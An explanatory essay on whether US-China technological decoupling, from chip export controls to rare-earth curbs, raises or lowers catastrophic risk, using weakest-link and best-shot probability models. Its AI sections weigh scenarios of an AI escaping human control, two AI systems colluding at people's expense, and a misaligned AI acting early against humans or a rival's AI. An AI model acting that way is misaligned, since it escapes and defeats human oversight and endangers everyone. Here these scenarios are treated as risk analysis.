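# Does technological decoupling between the United States and China lower or raise catastrophic risk?

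## What decoupling means and how far the United States and China have gone

Technological decoupling is a state's policy of reducing its dependence on a rival's technology, supplies or markets, or of reducing the rival's access to its own. Since 2022 the United States has broadly restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. China has restricted exports of rare-earth metals and has proposed restricting exports of some of its AI. De-risking is a narrower form of decoupling that covers only the few goods or technologies a government judges dangerous to share or to depend on. There is no sharp line between the two, and a policy that one government calls de-risking can look much like decoupling to the other.

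Both policies reduce interdependence, a relation in which each side would suffer real harm if exchange between them stopped. If only one side would suffer, the other has leverage over it rather than interdependence with it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects. The familiar examples are nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. Another is loss of control over AI, where AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them. Recessions and lost export markets do not count. Most public debate about decoupling concerns prosperity or military advantage, but a policy could be bad for both and still make catastrophe less likely, or the reverse.

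In October 2022, a week after the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips, Stephen Clare asked how they would affect existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. Clare's Effective Altruism Forum post, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022), admitted to having no answer. The controls might slow Chinese AI, or they might eventually produce a strong, self-sufficient Chinese industry. They might make war more likely, because a break in supply chains would do less damage. They might also make war less likely, if the dangerous moment comes when a rising power overtakes a leading one and the controls delay it. Tension over chips could disrupt joint work on pandemics or climate change, but Clare did not think cooperation was always the solution, writing that "competition and policy diversification can make us more robust to risks".

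### Rivalry, trade and independence

It is easy to run three things together here: rivalry, a fall in trade, and technological independence. Each can occur without the others.

Rivalry is a contest over power and security, and rivals can still trade a good deal with each other. The American government has called China a strategic competitor since 2017. Yet Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sold China $2.4 billion of AI chips under licence in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

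Trade can fall without any rivalry, as it did across most of the world in 2009 when demand collapsed. Trade between two rivals can also fall while each stays as dependent on the other as before. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing in 2025 for the Internet Governance Project, gave the example of Samsung, which assembles smartphones in Vietnam but still gets components such as capacitors from China. An American who buys one of those phones adds nothing to the recorded imports from China, but the phone depends on Chinese suppliers further up the supply chain.

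Technological independence does not require hostility or less trade. The European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the United States, an ally, already operated GPS. Most phones now use both systems.

Different arguments about risk depend on different members of the trio. Those who hope that two separate technologies will not break down at the same moment need the technologies to be independent, which a tariff does not achieve. For those who worry that a frightened competitor will skimp on safety, the volume of trade may hardly matter. The Internet Governance Project post also distinguishes between kinds of decoupling. Joint research and reliance on the other side's suppliers can both decline without the two countries' technologies becoming any less alike. Governments can order those two declines more or less directly, but a licensing office does not decide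 whether engineers then take different technical approaches.

### The policies, 2022 to 2026

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad. The United States had long used such controls to keep AI technology from the Chinese military. In October 2022 it stopped trying to distinguish military buyers from civilian ones, because Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line, and restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the whole country. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the new controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". They targeted four chokepoints, which are stages of a supply chain that one firm or country controls and others cannot readily replace: the best chips, chip design software, chip manufacturing equipment, and the parts others might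 use to build that equipment.

The US government then expanded the rules to close gaps. Nvidia had made slower chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the government restricted those as well. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes a later round that restricted the specialised memory AI chips need, which neither earlier round had covered. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

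China's drive for self-reliance predates the American controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and in 2015 published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with targets for domestic content. Not every Chinese step towards independence is therefore a reaction to the controls, though they plainly made the programme more urgent. China has made progress, but it is hard to measure. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had raised its monthly capacity by about a tenth in a year, to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers. That total includes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. An industry expert whom Tao quotes concedes that China still lacks the most advanced lithography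 machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

China has its own chokepoints in the supply of critical minerals. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it generally banned sales of both, along with antimony, to the United States. All three are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of the 17 rare earths, a group of metals, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in missiles, electric cars and wind turbines. On 9 October it announced controls on five more and claimed authority over certain goods that foreign companies make outside China with Chinese materials or technology. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), notes that the October controls had terms similar to American rules, and that a Chinese spokesman presented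 them partly as a response to a US measure of 29 September against affiliates of blacklisted companies.

Most of the October controls never came into force. They were due to start on 8 November and 1 December 2025, but China suspended them for a year from 7 November after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. A similar suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony runs to 27 January, but it excludes American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The truce never covered the licences of April 2025.

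The United States also relaxed its controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that the controls had kept out of China, and in January 2026 the US government began to consider applications one by one. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This time the Chinese government held back, restricting imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments and gave no reason.

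Both governments announced new controls in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for uses such as national defence. Models with two trillion parameters or more could face restrictions. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names two existing Chinese models above that size, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. The draft has large gaps that appear deliberate. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that it leaves out foreign customers who use a Chinese model over the internet, and exempts technology that developers have already made public.

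A month later the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, went after rented computing. Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips had been paying to use them in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) gave the aim of its new rule as stopping customers from getting round the existing controls in this way. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the mechanism:

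- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more.
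- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, because officials think chips leak to China from there.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights. China had proposed its own control on exporting AI models a month earlier.

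On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, which bars them from buying advanced American technology without a licence. Most belong to the Megaspeed group, which US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. One is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had earlier denied wrongdoing.

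### What remains coupled

After four years of this the two countries still depend on each other a great deal, though unevenly.

Chinese companies still want American chips. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet firms each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before Nvidia stopped shipping them, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chips designed by Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running finished models. Training the most advanced models without foreign hardware is harder, and both countries rely on factories in Taiwan for that hardware.

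In minerals, the United States depends on China. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A share that large does not fall quickly, because new mines also need refineries to process their ore.

Trade in components is harder to track, because simple trade figures don't count a Chinese part inside a Vietnamese or Mexican product as Chinese. The Internet Governance Project found that which country relies on the other in AI depends on the field. China relies markedly on American work in basic machine-learning techniques, and the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing in robotics.

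Software is the least visible tie between the two countries. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is one example. American firms build products on such models. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. Customs data don't record a firm downloading weights to its own servers, so the extent of this dependence is largely guesswork. Beijing could stop the next release, but it cannot recall the copies already in use.

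Decoupling has gone furthest in advanced AI chips, but even there neither government's policy has been consistent. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group in December 2026, predicts that Washington's policy will remain a muddled compromise between bargaining with China and seriously enforcing the export controls, partly because American officials fear retaliation. It also predicts that Beijing will keep working towards self-reliance whatever Washington does.

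Decoupling could make a catastrophe more or less likely by several paths:

- Two separate programmes mean two attempts at getting a dangerous technology right, and two chances of getting it wrong.
- Separated rivals may develop different technologies, or may go on copying each other.
- American and Chinese AI systems may have different flaws, so that one fault or attack does not disable both.
- With fewer links between economies, a failure has fewer ways to spread, and help has fewer ways to arrive.
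- One country's technology may serve as a backup when the other's fails, provided that users can switch to it.
- Less trade means that each side has less to lose from a war.
- Changes in who depends on Taiwan's chip factories may alter the incentives to attack or defend the island.
- Controls on chips may slow one competitor in the race to build advanced AI, or may drive both to hurry.
- Separation may weaken the contacts and leverage on which arms control and joint safety work rely.
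- Two powers that can each stand alone may prevent either from ruling permanently over everyone.

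## When two independent programmes lower risk and when they raise it

Whether two independent programmes are safer than one depends on the disaster. A second team developing a vaccine improves the chance that the world gets one that works, but a second laboratory handling a dangerous virus makes an escape more likely. People who think decoupling makes the world safer often start from the idea that two attempts are better than one, as they are in the vaccine case.

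The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in 1983 for public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them. He pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes depends only on the smallest contribution and sometimes only on the largest, whereas economists had usually assumed that it was the sum of all contributions. For example, a dike around an island holds back the sea only as well as its lowest stretch. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount the community gets. The best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum.

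Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied the idea to global threats in the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Barrett's best-shot example, described in a review by Anomaly (2009), is an asteroid headed for Earth, which one capable country could deflect for everyone. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* notes that the disease would still exist if health workers there had failed to contain it. Polio spread to 20 countries after religious leaders and authorities in northern Nigeria boycotted the vaccine in 2003–2004, according to *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines*.

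Risks can be classified by the same rules. The world escapes a best-shot risk if any programme succeeds, but a weakest-link risk becomes a disaster if any programme fails.

### The arithmetic for two programmes

Suppose that two programmes each fail with probability p, and that their failures have correlation r. If r is 0, they fail independently, and the chance that both fail is p × p. If r is 1, they always fail together, and the chance is simply p. In between, correlation adds r times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p:

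P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

To get the chance that at least one fails, add the two separate chances and take away the overlap, which the sum counts twice:

P(at least one fails) = 2p − P(both fail)

With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both fail: disaster if the risk is best-shot | At least one fails: disaster if the risk is weakest-link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
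| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Two programmes that always fail together carry the same risk as one. If each has a 10% chance of failing, making them fully independent lowers the chance of a best-shot disaster, which happens only if both fail, from 10% to 1%. It also raises the chance of a weakest-link disaster, which happens if either fails, from 10% to 19%.

The two probabilities in each row of the table add up to 0.2, and in general they sum to 2p. So if p stays the same, diversity can lower one only by raising the other. Anyone who says that varied technology makes the world more robust is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the risk is best-shot.

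The United States and China already have separate AI companies and laboratories, so decoupling seldom turns one programme into two. It can change how alike the programmes are (r) and how carefully each side works (p). Researchers can estimate r for AI models by giving two of them the same questions and counting how many both get wrong, but there is no such test for p when the failure is a catastrophe.

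### When rivalry changes the odds

Decoupling would probably change p. Rivals may hurry, or lose access to each other's safety findings. But a country short of chips might move more slowly and have more time to be careful.

Whether two independent programmes carry less risk than one shared programme depends on how often each fails and on the type of risk. Suppose the shared programme fails 10% of the time and each independent programme fails with probability q. Against a best-shot risk, where only one programme has to succeed, the pair does better if q² is below 0.1. Each can therefore fail up to about 31.6% of the time, roughly three times as often as the shared programme. Against a weakest-link risk, where both have to succeed, the pair does better only if 1 − (1 − q)² is below 0.1. Each must then fail less than about 5.1% of the time, roughly half as often as the shared programme.

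The 10% failure rate is only an illustration, and the result for best-shot risks depends heavily on it. If the shared programme failed 1% of the time, each independent programme could fail up to ten times as often before the advantage disappeared. For weakest-link risks, each would still have to fail about half as often as the shared programme.

Independence also matters a good deal. If r is 0.5 rather than 0, the break-even point for a best-shot risk drops from 31.6% to about 17%, while the break-even point for a weakest-link risk rises only from 5.1% to 6.8%. Separation could easily raise both kinds of risk if it made both sides careless but left them with similar flaws.

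Incentives also affect p, and they differ between the two types of risk. You have a reason to do your part when your own neglect will bring disaster on everyone, including you, and a reason to free-ride when someone else's success will protect you anyway. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in turn. As theory predicted, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

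A little mistrust may be useful for best-shot risks, which gives the diversity argument some support. A government has a stronger reason to try to develop a vaccine when it cannot count on receiving one from its rival.

Mistrust is more of a problem for weakest-link risks, because a country may be willing to do its part but unable to. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without outside help, and that raising the money was hard even though the benefits to the world exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. Often the cheapest way to reduce a weakest-link risk is to help whoever is least able to control it, which is difficult if that is the rival you are trying to cut off.

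### More than two actors

If each of n independent programmes has a probability p of failing, the chance that all fail is pⁿ, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten programmes that each fail 10% of the time will almost never all fail, but there is a 65% chance that at least one does.

A programme can also fail through bad judgement, when the people in charge do something they should have left alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model such decisions in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several actors who all want what is best for the world can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each actor estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic actor determines whether the step is taken.

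Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, where 1 is the typical size of an error (one standard deviation). A single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 29% with two actors and about 50% with four. None of the actors in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

By the same arithmetic, a second actor also makes a good step more likely to be taken. If the true value is +1, one actor takes the step 84% of the time, and at least one of two actors does so 97.5% of the time. So one could think, in the words of a forum reply's title, that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks have often done good, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

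Actors who know about the curse can correct for it, even without talking to one another, by requiring a higher estimate of the benefit before they act. In one version of the model, a lone actor should act on any positive estimate, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four. Actors can also pool their information or agree to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped their experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

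Rival governments are badly placed to use these remedies. They share less information, and national laws don't solve the problem, since the country most optimistic about a project is the one most likely to permit it. The model also assumes goodwill, whereas a government might go ahead with a project it knew to be bad for the world because it was good for the country.

Rivalry can also distort the estimates themselves. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

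### Which risks are which

Vaccine discovery is a best-shot problem, meaning that one success is enough. If four independent teams each have an even chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 6%. Once a vaccine exists, the disease can still persist wherever too few people receive it. But an unevenly distributed vaccine is better than none, so separate research programmes are probably a gain on balance.

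Asteroid defence is also a best-shot problem. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, a typical threat might leave time for more than one attempt at deflection, so a second country with a different rocket would be a backup. Aerospace Corporation (2021) estimates that nearly 190 countries could not defend themselves and that a deflection campaign would cost about $1 billion per launch. The article in Resources is confident that the threat of extinction would produce the money, but Anomaly notes that leaders would still prefer that another country paid.

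International cooperation can weaken asteroid defence. The UN-endorsed group that plans deflection missions decides by consensus, and the Outer Space Institute warns that one member could therefore interfere with its recommendations. If two countries could each deflect an asteroid alone, neither would have to wait for the group to agree. The same technology could in principle push an asteroid towards Earth, which is a new danger. But Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that such a weapon would be indiscriminate, usable only once and hard to conceal. The added risk seems small compared with the benefit of a second chance at deflection.

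Laboratory escapes are a weakest-link risk. *The Corona-Pandemic* points out that an outbreak anywhere puts every other country at risk, and this applies to escaped viruses as well as natural ones. When the chance of an escape is small, two laboratories carry nearly twice the risk of one. Decoupling would add to the danger if scientists who no longer saw each other's results repeated the same hazardous experiments.

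Engineered pathogens combine both types. Anyone who makes and releases one can start a pandemic, which is a weakest-link risk, while the search for a treatment or vaccine is best-shot. The weakest-link part looks more important, because a contagious pathogen could spread worldwide before anyone had made enough vaccine. A second good vaccine programme would help, but it would not make up for the danger of a second programme that makes dangerous pathogens.

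### Why people disagree about AI

Loss of control over AI could belong to either type. Suppose that an AI system in one country escapes human control while a system of similar ability in the other remains under control. On one view, people could use the controlled system to detect the rogue one, repair the software under attack and help shut the rogue system down. Disaster would then require both programmes to fail. On the opposing view, one powerful rogue system is enough to cause disaster, so a second programme raises the risk by adding another chance of producing one.

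The disagreement comes down to one number. Let c be the chance that a loyal AI stops a rogue one. Then:

P(disaster) = P(both fail) + (1 − c) × P(exactly one fails)

The risk is purely best-shot when c is 1 and purely weakest-link when c is 0. For two independent programmes with p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.01 + (1 − c) × 0.18, which equals the single-programme risk of 0.10 when c is 0.5. This break-even point is the same for every value of p and for any correlation below 1. So if separation leaves p unchanged, it lowers risk when a loyal AI would stop a rogue one more than half the time. If rivalry raised p from 10% to 15%, a loyal AI would have to succeed about 70% of the time for separation to break even.

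Nobody knows what c is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons to expect a low number, at least for AI systems far more capable than people. One is that attack may be much easier than defence. For example, an AI could secretly prepare a lethal and highly contagious virus, and once it was released, a friendly AI might be of little use. This doesn't show that c is below one half, since a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be worth having. The paper also warns that two AI systems might collude at people's expense if both stood to gain. They might cooperate more easily than people do, because they can communicate fast and might be able to inspect each other's workings.

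Estimates of p are not much better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. Power-seeking AI might not cause a catastrophe, so the survey doesn't directly estimate p, but it doesn't suggest that p is negligible either.

Finding a reliable way to keep AI under control is a best-shot problem, and two research communities with different ideas may well do better than one. Using that method is a weakest-link problem if one rogue system is enough for disaster, because every developer then has to adopt it. The method must be shared before every developer can do so. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that one country can use safety knowledge without leaving less for others, but that safety research is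 often hard to separate from research that makes AI more powerful. Governments may keep safety research to themselves for that reason. Decoupling could therefore produce more varied safety ideas but leave each country with access to fewer of them.

### Where the model breaks down

The two programmes won't be equally reliable. Suppose a careful one fails 2% of the time and a careless one 30%, independently. Both fail only 0.6% of the time, but at least one fails 31.4% of the time. If the careful side halved its failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would fall only to 30.7%. A country facing a weakest-link risk may therefore gain very little from perfecting its own safeguards while its rival's stay poor. The sides may also differ in computing power, and a careless programme with too little to build a dangerous system may do no great harm.

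Failure can also be partial. A vaccine may prevent deaths without stopping the spread of a disease, and an escaped virus may infect three people and die out. For some dangers, such as climate change, the outcome depends on everyone's combined efforts rather than on the best or worst performer alone.

Each programme also faces its risk more than once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, recur as systems improve. A later system might be dangerous even if the first was safe. Several other dangers, including deliberate misuse, would remain even if AI did exactly what its developers wanted. If a programme has a 5% chance of disaster at each of five stages, its total risk is about 23%. With two such programmes, independent of each other, the chance that at least one has a disaster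 is about 40%.

The most serious omission is the effect that programmes may have on each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) might move against humans early to get ahead of another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) imagines an AI that defends computer networks and attacks any system it considers potentially hostile. A rival country's AI would be an obvious target. A disaster might happen even if neither programme failed, because capable AI agents that each serve their owners faithfully can still produce terrible results together, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains.

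These arguments concern systems that nobody has yet observed, but even a small chance that one system's failure would provoke the other's would change the arithmetic. Suppose two programmes each have an independent 10% chance of failing, and when only one fails, it sets off the other half the time. The chance that only one fails independently is 18%, so the chance that both end up failing is 1% plus half of 18%, or 10%, the same as the chance of failure with a single programme. The chance that at least one fails is still 19%.

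## Whether rivals build different technologies or copy each other

Decoupling can make two countries' failures less alike only if their technologies end up working differently. A country that can no longer buy a technology may have to find its own way of doing the same job. But a country afraid of falling behind has good reason to copy whatever works for its rival, because a copy is less likely to fail than an original design.

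Fear led the Soviet Union to copy the American plutonium bomb closely for its first atomic test in 1949. Spies had described the American bomb in detail, and everyone knew it would work. Soviet physicists were already working on their own design, which promised about twice the power at half the weight, but they did not test it until 1951.

### Computers and rocket engines in the Cold War

Soviet engineers designed many kinds of computer in the 1950s and 1960s. Moscow State University's Setun used three digits (−1, 0 and 1) instead of the usual two. The BESM-6, a fast scientific computer of the late 1960s, handled data in units of 48 bits, while IBM was settling on 32. A program for one Soviet machine would generally not run on another, so each type needed its own software, and there was never enough of it.

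IBM had dealt with the same problem in 1964 by announcing the System/360, a family of large and small computers that shared one instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies gave up most of their own civilian computer lines and set out to build a family to IBM's specification. They used their own components rather than copying the circuits part by part, but they reproduced the instruction set, the data formats and the connections to equipment such as disk drives. The machines could then run IBM's operating system and the huge stock of programs that Western customers had already written.

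Sergei Lebedev, who had led the design of the BESM-6, was among those who wanted to work with a British company instead of copying IBM's System/360. The British range, though, descended from an American imitation of the same machine. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the 360's successor, so they were a generation behind from the start. It is hard to say how much of the later lag came from copying, because Soviet factories also made unreliable components, which would have held back an original design too.

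All this happened while the West was refusing to sell the Soviet bloc its best computers. Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses as a guide to today's controls on China. Although the two sides traded few advanced computers, their machines grew more alike, so a hidden flaw in IBM's operating system could now affect Soviet computers too.

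Soviet rocket engineers, by contrast, developed staged-combustion engines, a type that the United States did not have. A large rocket engine needs a turbine to drive the pumps that force fuel and oxygen into its combustion chamber. The American F-1, which launched the Saturn V Moon rocket, burned a little propellant separately to turn the turbine and got little thrust from the exhaust. In a staged-combustion engine, the turbine's exhaust flows into the main chamber and burns there, which wastes less propellant and lets the engine run at a higher pressure.

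Kerosene makes this difficult because the gas that drives the turbine leaves soot if it contains too much fuel and can set the metal on fire if it contains too much oxygen. American companies had not built an oxygen-rich kerosene engine for flight, but Soviet engineers developed alloys and coatings that could survive the hot oxygen. Their NK-33, designed for the Soviet Moon rocket, ran at about twice the F-1's chamber pressure and got roughly 13% more thrust at sea level from the same flow of propellant.

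In the 1990s the American company Aerojet bought about three dozen NK-33 engines that had been in storage since the Soviet Moon programme ended. Lockheed Martin chose a newer Russian engine of the same type, the RD-180, for its Atlas rockets, and the first Atlas to use it flew in 2000. The Cold War had produced a useful alternative, but the United States could buy it only afterwards.

Software probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. A computer is more useful if it runs the programs everyone else has, so an original design puts its maker at a disadvantage. A rocket engine only has to fit its own rocket. IBM also sold its machines and manuals around the world, whereas engine makers on both sides kept their methods secret. Soviet engineers also had more to gain from getting high performance out of smaller kerosene engines, because they struggled to keep combustion stable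 in very large chambers and were slower to adopt hydrogen fuel.

Even the engines later converged. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress moved to end American reliance on the Russian RD-180 engine. The replacement, Blue Origin's BE-4, burns methane instead of kerosene but uses the same Russian method, oxygen-rich staged combustion.

### What patents and economic models can measure

Patents give some idea of whether the United States and China are moving apart, because they cite the earlier inventions they build on. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, combined the two countries' patent records to compare how readily inventors in each field of technology cite patents from the other country and from their own. A field is fully integrated if inventors cite both equally readily, and fully decoupled if they never cite the other country's patents. The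 paper measures dependence separately. China depends on the United States in a field if Chinese inventors rely on American patents more than American inventors rely on Chinese ones.

By these measures, the two countries became steadily more integrated between 2000 and 2020. China's dependence on American technology rose in the first decade and fell in the second. Within a field, however, decoupling predicted growing Chinese dependence, which predicted less decoupling later. This looks more like a cycle than a permanent separation. The figures predate the chip controls of October 2022, which may have broken the pattern.

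Chinese firms in decoupling fields took out more patents in the short term, but their productivity and market value were lower after two to three years, according to *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on China's economy. American firms lost about half as much market value, with no detectable change in their innovation. The summary attributes the Chinese losses to "reinventing the wheel". If that is right, many of the extra patents covered Chinese versions of things that already existed elsewhere, which adds little variety.

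Sanctions on particular companies had mixed effects. *Technological Decoupling* (2024) found that they reduced both the number and the quality of the targeted Chinese firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. But in a later summary of their work, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) reported that the targeted firms' suppliers became more productive and made more original inventions. This is the best sign in the patent record that blocked access leads to new ideas, but it isn't proof, because a patent office can treat an invention as new even if it works in much the same way as the American product it replaces.

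More recent patent studies differ on how much China depends on American research. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found little evidence of decoupling in AI. Chinese inventors drew heavily on recent American work, while Americans cited Chinese patents more selectively, and more often outside the core of AI. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced the science behind Chinese patents in every field. It translated the patents into English and matched them to earlier papers that used the same scientific phrases, rather than relying on citations, because Chinese patents tend to cite Chinese-language papers. The results suggest that cutting China off from American science may not impede Chinese innovation. Both findings can be true, because China could rely more on its own science overall and still follow the American lead in AI.

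Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated the economic losses from decoupling in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021). They modelled less trade, a less efficient division of work between industries, and slower spread of foreign knowledge. In their scenarios, many countries lost around 5% of their output.

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022), by Góes and Bekkers of the World Trade Organization, models what happens when trade becomes more expensive between an Eastern and a Western bloc, grouped by the similarity of countries' foreign policies. In the model, firms pick up ideas from the goods they buy, so a country that imports less from advanced economies also learns less. Some regions lose as much as 12% of their welfare, a measure of what people can afford to consume, and poorer regions lose most.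 The losses are much smaller in a version of the model without the spread of ideas.

These estimates are for a far more complete split than the one under way, and a 5% loss of output is far from a catastrophe. They also can't show whether less sharing produces more variety. Both models treat an idea that doesn't cross a border as lost productivity, and neither includes any benefit from a second idea that someone has because the first never reached them.

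Suppose two teams are looking for a reliable way to keep AI under control, and each has a 50% chance of finding one. If they share ideas, their failures might have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a 62.5% chance that at least one team succeeds. If isolation made their failures independent, each team's chance could fall to about 39% before the chance of at least one success dropped below 62.5%. Variety can therefore make up for some lost progress. But if the isolated teams copy each other anyway and the correlation stays at 0.5, any lost progress makes it less likely that at least one succeeds.

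### Did the controls help China replace foreign technology?

In 2018 the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* listed 35 technologies that China had to import and could not easily replace. The articles blamed this dependence only partly on Chinese engineers. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* explains that Chinese companies often preferred trusted foreign components to untested domestic ones, so domestic suppliers lacked customers.

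Replacing an imported technology can be hard even after a country learns to make it. The newsletter theasymmetric gives the example of ballpoint pens. In 2011 the Chinese government launched a project to make the tiny steel balls in pen tips, which China imported. Five years and 60 million yuan later, a state-owned steelmaker succeeded. But the balls did not work well with the pen makers' Swiss machine tools or their Japanese and German ink, and the pen makers were reluctant to use them. China reportedly still imports 80% of its ballpoints.

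An export control changes this calculation, because a company that cannot buy the foreign part has to put up with the domestic one, and its orders then pay for improvements. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* calls this "designing out" and gives the example of the Mate 60 Pro phone, in which Huawei replaced chips from the American company Qualcomm. The rule of November 2026 is having a similar effect. Rhodium Group notes that, besides restricting rented computing, the rule tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that designers turned to Chinese suppliers within days, though industry insiders expect that supplies of AI chips could suffer in the short term.

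The title of an article by Hale (2026), *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, gives one report's conclusion. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* is more measured. It says the controls disrupted China's access to the best chips and equipment, but made only limited progress towards their aims and "clearly accelerated" the drive for self-reliance.

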